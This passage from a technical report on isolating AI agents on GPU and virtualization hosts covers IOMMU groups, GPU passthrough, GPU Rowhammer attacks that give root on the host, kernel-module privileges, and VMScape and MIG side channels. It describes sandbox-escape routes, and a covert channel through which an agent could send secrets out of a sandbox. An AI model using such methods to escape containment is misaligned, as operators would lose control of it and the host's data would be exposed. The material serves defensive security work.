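| 7,300 MiB | None | The IOMMU blocks the access |

The guest gains nothing by guessing the real address 7,300 MiB, because the IOMMU treats every address from the GPU as one to translate.

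For containers, the host's own driver runs the GPU. The IOMMU's table then covers the buffers that the driver shares with the card and any program memory that the driver has pinned for it. If the host's settings turn translation on, the card can't reach the rest of the kernel's memory. But the IOMMU checks only where the card writes, not what it writes, so the driver has to check the data itself.

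### Why some devices must move together

PCI Express, the standard connection for GPUs and other cards, links devices through a tree of switches. Each memory request carries the sender's identity, which the IOMMU uses to pick the right table. This can fail because some bridges for older devices forward requests from several devices under one identity, and some switches pass requests directly from one device to another, bypassing the IOMMU.

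Linux puts devices in the same IOMMU group when it can't reliably isolate them from each other. Suppose a GPU and a network card share a switch that allows direct traffic between them, and the operator gives only the GPU to a guest. The guest could make the GPU write to the network card's control registers, and then use the card to read or overwrite any memory that the host shares with it. The IOMMU would allow this because the requests would come from the network card.

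Linux therefore won't assign the GPU to a guest while a host driver still controls the network card. The operator can give both devices to the same guest or leave the network card unused. Groups are often small. A graphics card, for example, usually shares one only with its own sound device. Some hobbyists patch the kernel to split larger groups, but the patch changes only the kernel's records, so the devices can still reach each other.

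### Passing a GPU through to a guest

Linux does passthrough with VFIO, a framework that lets an ordinary program such as QEMU control a physical device. The administrator first detaches the GPU from NVIDIA's driver on the host, so host programs and containers can no longer use that card. The administrator then binds the GPU to a small VFIO driver, which has no graphics or compute code and only makes the device available through a node under /dev/vfio.

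QEMU opens the node and maps the guest's memory through VFIO. VFIO pins the guest's pages and adds them to the GPU's IOMMU table, so a guest with 64 GiB of memory normally occupies 64 GiB of host memory for as long as it runs.

Next, QEMU maps the card's registers and memory into the guest's address space. It still emulates some of the configuration registers so that the guest can't change how the card fits into the host's address map. The guest starts, finds a GPU and loads NVIDIA's driver. Most commands then go from the guest to the card without the host's kernel handling them.

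When the guest stops, VFIO removes the mappings, and resets the card if it supports a reset. Another guest can then use it, or the administrator can give it back to the host's driver.

Passthrough replaces NVIDIA's driver on the host with VFIO, the IOMMU code, KVM and QEMU. An agent's CUDA programs send their ioctls to the guest's kernel, so a flaw in how the driver handles them gives the agent control of only the guest. The agent doesn't need a VFIO node, because QEMU holds it.

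The drawback of passthrough is that untrusted code may control real hardware. Marek Marczykowski-Górecki, who leads development of the Qubes operating system, tested passthrough on four generations of NVIDIA cards. In *GPU Security* (2024), he says that the IOMMU protects the host's memory while the guest runs, but he lists two other attacks to consider. A guest might hang the whole machine or damage the card, for example by turning off its protection against overheating.

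Resetting a card returns its registers to their starting state, but it may leave a guest's data in the card's memory, and it doesn't undo any changes the guest made to firmware or settings in the card's permanent storage. Manufacturers sign firmware to make tampering harder. Some cards also fail to reset properly and can't be used again until the operator restarts the host.

### Flipping bits with ordinary memory accesses

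A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program accesses the same rows often enough, cells in neighbouring rows can lose charge until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, even if the program has no permission to access those neighbouring rows. This is called Rowhammer, and researchers first described it in 2014 for the memory that CPUs use.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first such flips on a separate graphics card. They produced eight on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and used flips to cut the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. The attack could ruin another tenant's results, but it didn't give the attacker control of anything.

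A GPU has its own page tables, which confine each program to its share of the card's memory. NVIDIA's cards store these tables in the same memory that programs can hammer. Each entry records whether an address refers to the card's memory or to the machine's main memory. A program that gains control of an entry can use the card to read and write both.

Three teams turned this weakness into attacks on the host and presented them in the same conference session in 2026. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, found bit flips on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000 cards tested, so the 2025 result wasn't specific to one card. Once the team had found a suitable weak bit, their program took an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials to gain access to any location in main memory.

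Wan, Guo and colleagues showed in *GeForge* that the problem also affects the RTX 3060, a common desktop card. They found more than 1,100 bit flips in its memory and also gained root on the host.

Both attacks need the IOMMU to be off. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, quotes a press report that this is the default in BIOS settings, so the condition is common. Tom's Hardware, in *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, wrongly presents this requirement as a strength by writing that GeForge works "even when" the IOMMU is off. Wan and colleagues report that the attack reaches main memory only without an IOMMU.

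### GPUBreach

The third team's attack, described in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), works with the IOMMU enabled. It uses an ordinary CUDA program on an RTX A6000 with error correction off to gain root on the host.

In this attack, the IOMMU restricted the compromised card to the memory that the host had mapped for it. But that memory included buffers in which the card's management hardware writes messages for the driver. The driver used sizes and counts from those messages without checking them, so a false value could make it overwrite other kernel memory. The team found dozens of places in the driver that relied on unchecked data from the card.

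The program must also learn where certain things are in the kernel's memory, which the team assumes it can do through known side channels. The attack needs the memory-sharing feature behind /dev/nvidia-uvm. Turning that feature off would hinder the attack, but CUDA programs need that device node, so this is rarely practical for an agent that uses a GPU.

The driver flaw is separate from the memory fault and affects more cards. Lin and colleagues confirmed it on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card by simulating the bit flips, since neither card produced real ones. The exploit worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. They propose that the driver copy and check everything the card sends, as a kernel already must with data from programs.

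gVisor's nvproxy would probably not stop GPUBreach, although nobody appears to have tested this. The hammering consists of normal memory accesses by the GPU, which don't pass through nvproxy, and the attack's requests to the driver are of kinds that real CUDA programs make.

GPUBreach also endangers other workloads on the same card. In one test, the attacking program recovered another program's private encryption key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. In another, it changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, after which the accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%.

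### What error correction costs

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA's main advice was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). With ECC on, the card stores check bits alongside the data, which let it correct any single flipped bit in a small block and detect two. Three or more flips can defeat ECC, because the block may look as if only one bit is wrong, and the card then "corrects" it to the wrong data.

On the RTX A6000, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB of the card's 48 GB. Hu and colleagues found that it slows programs by 3% to 10%. That overhead is modest for a machine that runs untrusted code, but many operators leave ECC off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The same group later rented cards from a provider that gave customers no option to turn it on.

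### GPUThor

ECC stopped all the earlier attacks because they caused so few flips that two or three rarely fell in the same block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more intense way to hammer. With ECC off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of card, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Finding a usable flip and taking control of the card's page tables took about a minute on each model, whereas the older method took almost 22 hours on the A6000.

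The team then turned ECC on and searched four of the A6000's memory banks. They found 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one that it corrected wrongly without reporting a problem. Each kind of error led to root access on the host, under different conditions.

Because the error went unreported, the attacker had as much time as it needed and could reuse the driver flaw from GPUBreach, so this version worked with the IOMMU on. When an error is detected, the driver shuts down every program on the GPU about 10 milliseconds later. That was too little time for the GPUBreach method but enough for a direct write to main memory, which requires the IOMMU to be off.

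| Attack | Cards with real flips | ECC | IOMMU | Result on the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Access to all main memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Root |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Root |
| GPUThor, unreported error | RTX A6000 | On | On | Root |
| GPUThor, detected error | RTX A6000 | On | Off | Root |

The evidence against relying on ECC and the IOMMU together thus rests on a single error on one card. That error is unlikely to be unique, since the search covered only about 1% of the 384 banks that Hu and colleagues count on an A6000. Still, a program on another card might have to search for a long time. The team needed four days to find suitable errors on its own A6000, and the attack then took less than two minutes. The team also assumed that no other user shared the card and, for the version with the IOMMU off, that the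 attacker knew where a record was in kernel memory.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* overstates the attack's reach by reporting that it gives root with ECC on across four workstation cards. The GPUThor team could turn ECC on only for the A6000 it owned, because the other three cards were rented. The article also reports that the team planned to release its code on 15 November 2026, so operators should assume that attackers can get it.

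Both protections are still worth having. ECC turns an attack that takes a minute into one that may take days, and the errors it reports can alert an administrator. But a program can also use those errors to cause outages, because each uncorrectable error forces a GPU reset. The team caused about one an hour on the A6000. If a cloud company needs 18 minutes to bring a machine back, the machine would be down for about five and a half hours a day.

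The damage can also outlast the program. After an uncorrectable error, the card permanently replaces the affected row with a spare, and each bank has eight spares. The team used up all the spares in one bank within 18 hours. After that, errors in the bank persisted through resets and restarts, and the card qualified for return to NVIDIA as defective. A hostile customer could therefore leave the next customer with a less reliable card.

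NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, forwarded it to its members and noted that the attack had no CVE number. Administrators who track vulnerabilities only by CVE number could miss the attack.

### Which kinds of memory are affected

All the demonstrated flips on separate graphics cards are in GDDR6 memory on NVIDIA cards from the 2020 Ampere generation. In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues found no flips on two other Ampere cards, an A10 and a laptop RTX 3080.

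They also found none on newer cards from the Ada generation, on an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X, or on an A30 with HBM2, a type of stacked memory. Hu and colleagues got the same result on eight Ada workstation cards. They describe the cards' memory as GDDR6X, but GPUThor appears to class it as GDDR6, so it isn't clear whether the memory type or the newer design made the difference.

None of the four teams demonstrated an attack on GDDR7, or on HBM3, which NVIDIA uses in large AI cards such as the H100. Both types of memory correct some errors inside the chip.

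This is reassuring for today's data centres, but weak evidence that the newer cards are safe. Researchers went from eight bit flips on one card to hundreds of thousands per gigabyte in about a year. Hu and colleagues also cite earlier work that found Rowhammer in HBM2 chips. NVIDIA's 2025 notice listed Hopper and Blackwell, its newer data-centre generations, among those that Rowhammer may affect.

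### Would passthrough contain the attack?

None of the four teams tested whether passthrough would keep such an attack inside a guest. The following inference from how the parts work suggests that it would contain the attacks shown so far.

A virtual machine doesn't prevent the bit flips. GPUThor produced them on rented cards from inside virtual machines. But GPUBreach's final step attacks the kernel that runs NVIDIA's driver, which with passthrough is the guest's kernel, so the program would gain root in the guest. If it then used the card to access main memory, the IOMMU would limit it to the guest's own pages. GDDRHammer and GeForge depend on the IOMMU being disabled, which shouldn't be the case for a card that the operator has passed through, because VFIO normally requires an IOMMU.

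More generally, Rowhammer gives an attacker with root in the guest little extra power over the host, because that attacker can already program the card to use any address. Passthrough is safe only if the IOMMU protects the host from such accesses.

The inference doesn't rule out an escape through a flaw in the host's IOMMU code, VFIO or KVM, and the guest could still crash the card or perhaps the machine. It also doesn't cover setups where several guests share one GPU, because the host then usually still runs its own GPU driver.

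The host may be most at risk after the guest has gone, when the administrator returns the card to the host's driver. If the guest changed something on the card that survives a reset, the driver would again be reading messages from hardware that an attacker had controlled. GPUBreach shows how little the driver checked those messages. An operator who passes a GPU to untrusted agents should therefore keep that card for guests and not share it with the host or its containers.

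## Kernel modules and the privileges needed to load them

A device node is useless unless the host's kernel contains the driver behind it. Linux distributions ship most drivers as kernel modules, files of compiled code that the kernel can load while running. NVIDIA's nvidia.ko is a module, and KVM and virtual network drivers usually are too. Anyone who can load any module they choose controls the kernel, so a container with that permission on the host is no longer isolated from it.

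A program loads a module with the system call init_module or finit_module. According to the Linux man-pages' *init_module(2)*, the kernel copies the module into its own memory, links it to the kernel's other code and runs the module's init function. That function has all the kernel's privileges, so it could give a process in the container root access to the host or read the memory of every other container. The kernel checks that the module matches its own version, which prevents accidental mismatches but doesn't stop a malicious module built for that version.

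### Who loads the module

Saying that a workload "needs a kernel module" can mean that the workload has to load it, that the administrator should load it beforehand, or that the kernel will load it automatically. These three cases require very different privileges.

A workload needs the CAP_SYS_MODULE capability to load or unload kernel modules itself, according to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*. Docker's default capabilities, as listed by Red Hat, don't include it, and Docker's default seccomp profile blocks the system calls for loading modules. The `--privileged` option grants every capability and turns off the seccomp filter.

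A Baeldung tutorial notes that modprobe, the usual command for loading modules, fails even in a privileged Docker container because it looks for modules in /lib/modules, which the container doesn't have by default. This doesn't protect the host, because a program in the container can bring its own module and pass it directly to the kernel.

Root in a rootless container can't load kernel modules, even in privileged mode, because the kernel requires CAP_SYS_MODULE on the host, not just inside a user namespace. According to Podman's manual, a rootless container cannot have more privileges than the account that started it.

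Most workloads only need the administrator to load a module in advance. The administrator runs modprobe on the host, usually at start-up, and passes the resulting device node to the container. The workload can then use the driver but cannot choose which code the kernel runs.

People still ask for the stronger permission, CAP_SYS_MODULE. A user of VyOS, an operating system for routers, asked it to support the capability for containers in order to run Tailscale, a private networking program, in one. Another user replied that the setting should carry a warning because the container "might not be as isolated as you think". Tailscale can use the kernel's tun driver, so loading tun on the host and passing its device node to the container would normally make the capability unnecessary.

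### Automatic loading

The kernel can also load a module when an ordinary program tries to use a feature that needs it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Documentation for /proc/sys/kernel/* gives the example of mounting a filesystem type that the kernel doesn't yet support. The kernel runs modprobe, which finds and loads the module for that filesystem. Modprobe runs on the host with the host's files, so a container can't substitute its own module. But it can cause the host to load a module that nobody on the machine uses, and then exploit a flaw in it.

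Kernel developers accept this risk within limits. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* says that an unprivileged user should never be able to choose a specific module to load, but it treats loading through a subsystem's predefined names as expected behaviour. A request for a network protocol may therefore load a protocol module but shouldn't load a filesystem module.

Two sets of flaws in 2026 were in rarely used modules like these. *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026) traces Copy Fail to algif_aead, a module that gives programs access to the kernel's encryption functions. The flaw lets a local user become root and may help an attacker escape a container, though nobody had published an escape when Ubuntu issued the advisory. CERT-EU, the security team for the European Union's institutions,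 told administrators to deal first with Kubernetes machines and automated build servers that run untrusted code. Hosts for AI agents belong in the same group.

Until fixed kernels were ready, Ubuntu shipped a configuration line that stops modprobe from loading algif_aead. Most programs can do the same encryption without the kernel, although Stanescu warns that a few may break. Docker's default seccomp profile now blocks the type of socket that programs use to reach the module. Seccomp can do this reliably because the socket type is passed as a plain number in the system call, unlike the data that an ioctl argument points to.

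Dirty Frag is a pair of flaws that became public on 7 May. According to Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026), one is in the esp4 and esp6 modules, which encrypt traffic for private networks that use IPsec, and the other is in rxrpc, which supports the AFS distributed filesystem. The advisory warns that blocking only the esp modules or only rxrpc leaves the other flaw exploitable. Blocking all three modules breaks IPsec and AFS, which few sandbox hosts use.

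When researchers later disclosed another flaw, Fragnesia, Ubuntu's temporary remedy was to block the same modules as for Dirty Frag. Ubuntu advises removing such blocks once the kernel is fixed, which is reasonable for a general-purpose system. On a host that only runs agents, keeping them does no harm if no one uses the modules' features.

### The modules AI workloads need

The table lists the modules that AI workloads most often need and the kernel code that each one exposes to a program with access to its device node.

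| Module | Device node | What it enables | Host code a program can then reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| kvm, with kvm_intel or kvm_amd | /dev/kvm | Fast virtual machines and phone emulators | KVM's commands and its handling of guests |
| tun | /dev/net/tun | Virtual network interfaces | Network code that processes packets the program wrote |
| vhost_net, vhost_vsock | /dev/vhost-net, /dev/vhost-vsock | Faster guest networking, and direct connections between guest and host | Code that reads request queues in the guest's memory |
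| fuse | /dev/fuse | Filesystems that an ordinary program provides | Filesystem code that acts on the program's replies |
| binder_linux | /dev/binder | Android in a container | Android's system for passing messages between programs |
| nvidia, nvidia-uvm | /dev/nvidiactl and others | CUDA programs | NVIDIA's driver |

On Intel and AMD machines, nesting is a parameter of the KVM module, so loading the module also determines whether guests can use nested virtualization. Arnold warns that a host without a loaded KVM module isn't necessarily safe, since something may load it later.

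QEMU uses tun to connect a guest to the network. The program that holds the interface can write packets to it as if they had arrived over a cable. The kernel must already handle hostile packets from outside, but this program may also supply details that normally come from a trusted driver, such as how to split a large packet. Vhost creates a similar risk from the guest itself, because the host's kernel reads queues that a hostile guest can change at any moment.

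FUSE is mainly useful to agents that build or run containers. Container images consist of layers, and fuse-overlayfs can combine them without root on the host. The kernel passes each file request to the FUSE program and waits for a reply. A malicious program can send malformed replies. It can also delay a reply to hold a kernel operation open, which makes some timing flaws elsewhere in the kernel easier to exploit.

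In *Running a container inside a non-privileged microVM, on an Apple Silicon Mac*, Murata ran containers without /dev/fuse by using vfs, a simpler storage method, but recommends it only for demonstrations. Vfs copies whole layers instead of combining them, so an agent that builds many images would use much more time and disk space.

Whether the host needs the binder module depends on how Android runs. A phone emulator runs Android with its own kernel, which includes binder, so the host doesn't need the module. Running Android in an ordinary container avoids KVM but requires binder on the host, and every app's system calls go to the host's kernel. The emulator is the better choice for an untrusted agent, provided that a trusted monitor holds /dev/kvm.

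NVIDIA's modules can be loaded in advance. In a 2017 mailing-list exchange, a developer known as Solar Designer described a GPU machine whose start-up script runs NVIDIA's tools to load the driver and its memory module, then turns off automatic module loading. GPU programs continue to work because the modules they need are already loaded.

### What NET_ADMIN adds

Workloads that use virtual networking often request NET_ADMIN, as OSWorld's start-up command does. This capability allows a process to configure interfaces, routes and firewall rules, capture all traffic that reaches an interface (promiscuous mode), and accept connections for any address. Red Hat's copy of Docker's list of default capabilities doesn't include NET_ADMIN.

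A container normally has its own network stack, so NET_ADMIN lets it reconfigure its own interfaces but not the host's. If the operator also starts the container with Docker's host networking option, the container shares the host's network stack, and the workload could switch off the host's firewall.

The larger risk is to the shared kernel, because a process with NET_ADMIN can reach more kernel code by configuring firewall rules, traffic shaping and tunnels in unusual combinations. The capability doesn't let a process load a module directly, but the kernel may load networking modules automatically when the process requests a type of interface or firewall rule that isn't yet available.

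An operator can often avoid the grant by using QEMU's user-mode network, which forwards a guest's connections through ordinary sockets and needs neither tun nor NET_ADMIN. It is slower, but a desktop or phone test rarely moves enough data for this to matter. Alternatively, the administrator can create the virtual interface beforehand and assign it to the account that runs QEMU.

### Signatures, lockdown and disabled loading

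Linux can require a digital signature on every module. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel module signing facility*, the kernel holds a set of public keys and checks each module's signature against them. In permissive mode, it still loads unsigned modules but marks itself as "tainted". In enforced mode, it loads only modules with a valid signature from one of those keys.

A signed module can still have flaws, because the signature only shows who approved it. The vulnerable versions of algif_aead and esp4 were standard distribution modules, so a workload with CAP_SYS_MODULE could load them even with signing enforced. Blocking them in modprobe's configuration wouldn't prevent this, because the workload can call the kernel directly. The workload could also unload KVM while no virtual machines are running and reload it with nesting turned on.

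NVIDIA's driver is awkward to sign if the administrator compiles it on the host, because the compiled module needs a signature from a trusted key. The kernel's documentation says to destroy the private key or keep it somewhere secure. If the key stays on the host for convenience, an attacker who becomes root there can sign a malicious module.

Enforced signing doesn't stop root from changing the kernel in other ways, such as writing to its memory through /dev/mem. Kernel lockdown blocks these methods. The Linux man page *kernel_lockdown(7)* lists what lockdown restricts, including unsigned modules, direct access to hardware registers, and kexec, which replaces the running kernel with another. Linux developer Matthew Garrett explains on the blog mjg59 that lockdown's integrity mode keeps root from modifying the kernel, while the stricter confidentiality mode also keeps root from reading the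 kernel's secrets.

Ubuntu's *Kernel protections* says that Ubuntu has used lockdown's integrity mode since version 20.04, but that enforcement depends on Secure Boot, a firmware feature that checks the signature of the software that starts the machine. A host without Secure Boot may therefore have no lockdown. Lockdown also doesn't make a privileged container safe, because it doesn't protect the host's disks.

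Administrators can also turn loading off. Setting the path to modprobe to an empty string stops all automatic loading but still lets root load modules by hand. The setting `modules_disabled` stops all loading and unloading, and nobody can reverse it until the machine restarts. Cook, who introduced the setting in the code change *modules*, intended it for use after start-up, once the system has loaded everything it needs. The kernel's documentation pairs it with a similar switch for kexec, which root could otherwise use to start a different kernel.

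| Host setting | A module the workload wrote | A distribution module, loaded with CAP_SYS_MODULE | Automatic loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional signatures | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Block in modprobe's configuration | Allowed | Allowed | Refused for that module |
| Empty modprobe path | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Enforced signatures or lockdown | Refused | Allowed | Allowed for signed modules |
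| `modules_disabled` | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The last row suits a host that runs the same kind of workload all day. Its administrator has to load KVM, tun, the GPU driver and any VFIO modules at start-up, and must restart the machine to update a driver or change KVM's nesting parameter. On a host with more varied work, an empty modprobe path is easier to manage, but the administrator should test it first because Docker may rely on automatic loading for its networks.

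None of these settings protects the host from a flaw in code that is already running. An attacker who takes over the kernel through /dev/kvm or the GPU driver doesn't need to load a module.

### A separate kernel for the workload

Some agents have to load modules, for example to develop a driver or test a change to Linux. They need their own kernel, which means a virtual machine. gVisor doesn't help because its user-space kernel can't load Linux modules.

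In Murata's test of this arrangement, which used Kata Containers, the workload ran on Linux 6.18 while the host ran 6.8. Murata avoids privileged mode but gives the container SYS_ADMIN, NET_ADMIN and several other capabilities, reasoning that the virtual machine is the security boundary. An agent that loads modules would also need CAP_SYS_MODULE, and the operator would have to supply modules built for the guest's kernel.

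A malicious module in the guest can't directly change the host's kernel, but it gives the workload full guest kernel privilege, which an attacker needs to exploit flaws such as Januscape. The hypervisor then has to withstand code that can use every processor feature and virtual device in the guest. The operator should remove any virtual devices the agent doesn't need and leave nested virtualization off where the task allows.

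If the agent needs root but not its own modules, the operator can load the necessary modules in the guest, then set `modules_disabled` and `kexec_load_disabled` before the agent starts. Lockdown in the guest blocks other routes from root to the kernel. The agent would then have to find a flaw in the guest's kernel before it could attack the hypervisor with full privilege. Because root could edit the guest's start-up files and reboot without these settings, the operator should discard the virtual machine when it stops rather than let it restart.

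## Leaks between workloads that share a processor or GPU

A workload with its own guest kernel still runs on the host's processor, which keeps traces of recent work. Another workload on the same chip can sometimes infer secrets from those traces, usually by timing its own operations. This kind of leak, called a side channel, gives the attacker no control of the host and happens even though every permission check works as intended.

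Two cooperating workloads can create a covert channel if one causes delays on purpose and the other measures them. An agent that holds a secret but has no network connection could use this channel to pass the secret to a neighbour with network access.

### How a processor's guesses leak data

Programs often reach a point where the next instruction depends on a value that is still on its way from main memory. Instead of waiting, the processor guesses where the program will go based on what happened before (branch prediction) and starts on the instructions it expects (speculative execution). If the guess is wrong, it discards the results and resumes from the right place.

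But the processor doesn't remove any data that the discarded instructions copied into the cache, a small, fast store that makes later reads of the same data quicker. Suppose those instructions read a secret byte with the value 83 and used it to choose which of 256 memory locations to read next. The processor discards the byte, but the contents of location 83 stay in the cache. An attacker who can time reads of all 256 locations finds that location 83 is faster to read than the others, and so learns the byte.

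Attacks of this kind, known as Spectre, date from 2018. *Virtual-machine escape* (Root, 2025) describes a version in which the attacker runs code that trains the predictor to make wrong guesses in another program. The usual defence is to clear the predictor's records when the processor switches between programs that don't trust each other.

### VMScape

*VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) found that Linux didn't clear the predictor when a guest stopped and QEMU, its virtual machine monitor, took over. Linux already cleared the predictor when it switched between processes or between guests, but a guest runs in the same process as its monitor, so neither rule applied. Co-author jcjgraf explains in an online discussion that AMD's Zen processors can't distinguish the predictor's records for an ordinary host program from those for a program in a guest. A program in the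 guest could therefore influence QEMU's guesses.

The team used this to read the memory of an unmodified QEMU process on an AMD Zen 4 processor at 32 bytes per second. Finding and copying a disk-encryption key took 1,092 seconds, about 18 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*. Copying a gibibyte at that speed would take more than a year, so an attacker has to look for something small and valuable. The attacker doesn't need root in the guest, whereas Januscape and the other nesting flaws require guest kernel privilege.

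The paper's abstract, in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's older Coffee Lake as vulnerable. Root writes that newer Intel processors resist the current version of the attack. But *VMSCAPE*, in the Linux kernel documentation, also lists Intel's Cascade Lake and its processors from Alder Lake onward, because related weaknesses affect them. Administrators should use the kernel's list to decide whether a host needs the fix.

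As jcjgraf points out, VMScape reads only the attacker's own monitor, so it isn't an attack between virtual machines. A neighbour is at risk if that monitor holds a key or password that also works elsewhere. Root's claim that the attack opens a direct path to data in neighbouring virtual machines is therefore too strong.

### What the Linux fix costs

Major Linux distributions released fixes after the team disclosed the flaw in 2025. The kernel now clears the predictor after a guest runs and before its monitor runs. It skips this step when KVM handles an exit itself and resumes the guest, so the overhead depends on how often the guest exits to QEMU.

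Gupta (2025), in *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant*, measured how much the VMSCAPE fix slowed network transfers between a guest and its host on an Intel server. The slowdown reached 12.5% with QEMU's user-mode network and 4.3% with vhost. It was less than 4% in every test of guests with four virtual processors.

Small disk operations can slow down much more. In the same mailing-list discussion, Wang (2025) reported 204,000 operations per second with the standard fix and 323,000 with a faster method that clears only the history of recent branches. If the faster method is no faster than having no fix, the standard fix reduced throughput by more than a third. The abstract's claim of minimal impact "in common scenarios" doesn't cover that workload. The faster method suits only some Intel processors, and kernel developers were still reviewing it in June 2026 (see the thread containing Gupta,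 2026, in *x86/bhi*).

Given these figures, withholding the vhost device nodes from a container carries a larger performance penalty, because QEMU then has to do more of the work. If a guest uses its disk heavily, the operator should measure the difference in performance before deciding whether to withhold them.

Clearing the predictor between programs doesn't isolate programs that run at the same time. Many processors support simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one core run two threads at once. For complete protection on such hosts, the kernel's documentation recommends also enabling STIBP, which stops one thread from influencing the other's predictions.

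Linux also doesn't apply the VMScape fix when it runs as a guest. Its developers reason that a nested hypervisor should already clear the predictor between itself and its guests. An operator who runs QEMU on a rented machine depends on that older protection.

### What a guest of its own protects

Each guest normally has its own monitor process, so VMScape exposes only what that process holds. In OSWorld's setup, this is mostly the guest's own memory and disk. An operator who also gives QEMU a password for network storage exposes that password to the agent. The attack targeted QEMU, but jcjgraf notes that Firecracker also shares a process with its guest.

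A monitor with no secrets of its own can still be useful to an attacker, because its memory includes the guest's. The kernel's documentation warns that an ordinary program in the guest may be able to attack the guest's kernel through the monitor, so running the agent as a non-root user doesn't reliably protect secrets elsewhere in its guest. But an agent that opens /dev/kvm itself gains nothing from VMScape, because it already controls the monitor.

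Two disclosures from late 2026 are a reason to give each agent its own guest rather than run several agents in one. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports side channels between processes inside a virtual machine. Customers have to patch the guest's operating system, then stop and restart the machine.

The other is Branch Target Reuse, a Spectre attack on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It targets just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a program runs, according to *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026). Browsers and the Linux kernel both contain such compilers. The attack can leak a Linux root password hash in minutes, according to *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026). From a container, the attack would target the host's kernel and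 its secrets. In a separate guest, it would target the guest's kernel, which shouldn't hold any of the host's passwords.

### Three ways to share one GPU

With time-sharing, programs take turns on the whole GPU and use the same compute units, caches and memory. Google Cloud advises customers not to use time-sharing for sandboxed pods because it doesn't fully isolate them from each other on the GPU. gVisor can't provide this isolation because a GPU's ordinary memory accesses don't pass through nvproxy.

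NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at the same time and can limit each one to a share of the compute units. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) notes that the programs still share caches and memory controllers. A fault in one program can also bring down the others. According to *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026), drivers from release 610 can stop faults from spreading, but only between fixed partitions of the compute units.

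Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware itself. Each partition gets its own compute units, memory and part of the main cache, according to *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025). An A100 with 40 GB of memory can hold seven of the smallest partitions. Each of these has a seventh of the compute units and an eighth of the memory, according to *OrigaMIG* (2026). Only some data-centre and high-end workstation cards support MIG. The available sizes are fixed, and the operator has to stop the workloads in a partition before resizing it.

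| Arrangement, with containers | Compute units | GPU memory | Caches and memory paths | Host's driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | Used in turns | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| MPS | Can be limited per program | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| MIG | Divided | Divided | Mostly divided | Shared |
| One GPU each | Separate | Separate | Separate on the card | Shared |

MIG also requires care over which device nodes a container can access. NVIDIA's *Device Nodes and Capabilities* explains that nodes under /dev/nvidia-caps control access to each partition, and that another node there lets a program create and destroy partitions. A process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN has all these permissions automatically, so adding that capability to a container can undo the separation between tenants. The nvproxy design withholds these nodes, so an operator who wants both gVisor and MIG should test the combination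 first.

### Leaks across MIG partitions

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that all MIG partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins an Arm processor to a GPU, share a limited pool of access counters. The GPU uses these counters to track its accesses to regions of main memory. After 256 accesses, the host's driver moves the busy page into the GPU's own memory.

A spy can detect another tenant's activity by reading its own page 254 times, waiting, and then reading it twice more. If the page doesn't move, the other tenant's activity has displaced the counter tracking the spy's reads. Two cooperating programs used this method to send 8,500 bits per second across partitions, with 1.5% of the bits wrong. At that rate, sending a megabyte would take about 16 minutes.

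A spy can also detect other tenants' activity by timing how long the driver takes to move a page, because the driver's work for those tenants causes delays. The team used this method to identify, with more than 90% accuracy, which language model a neighbour was running. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained the classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's. They also estimated the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a model processed, with an average error of 4.6, although this test used only 20 prompts and one small model.

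NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers reply that the attack doesn't require tenants to share NVLink. NVIDIA is right that nobody has read a neighbour's actual data this way, but a company may want to hide which model it runs, and the covert channel is fast enough to carry passwords and documents out of a sandbox.

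Other researchers have found leaks through MIG's address-translation cache, its divided data cache and its handling of page faults. The page-fault attack works even when each tenant has a virtual GPU with its own guest driver. MIG is still much better than time-sharing for untrusted code, but it doesn't isolate the partitions completely.

### Leaks between separate GPUs

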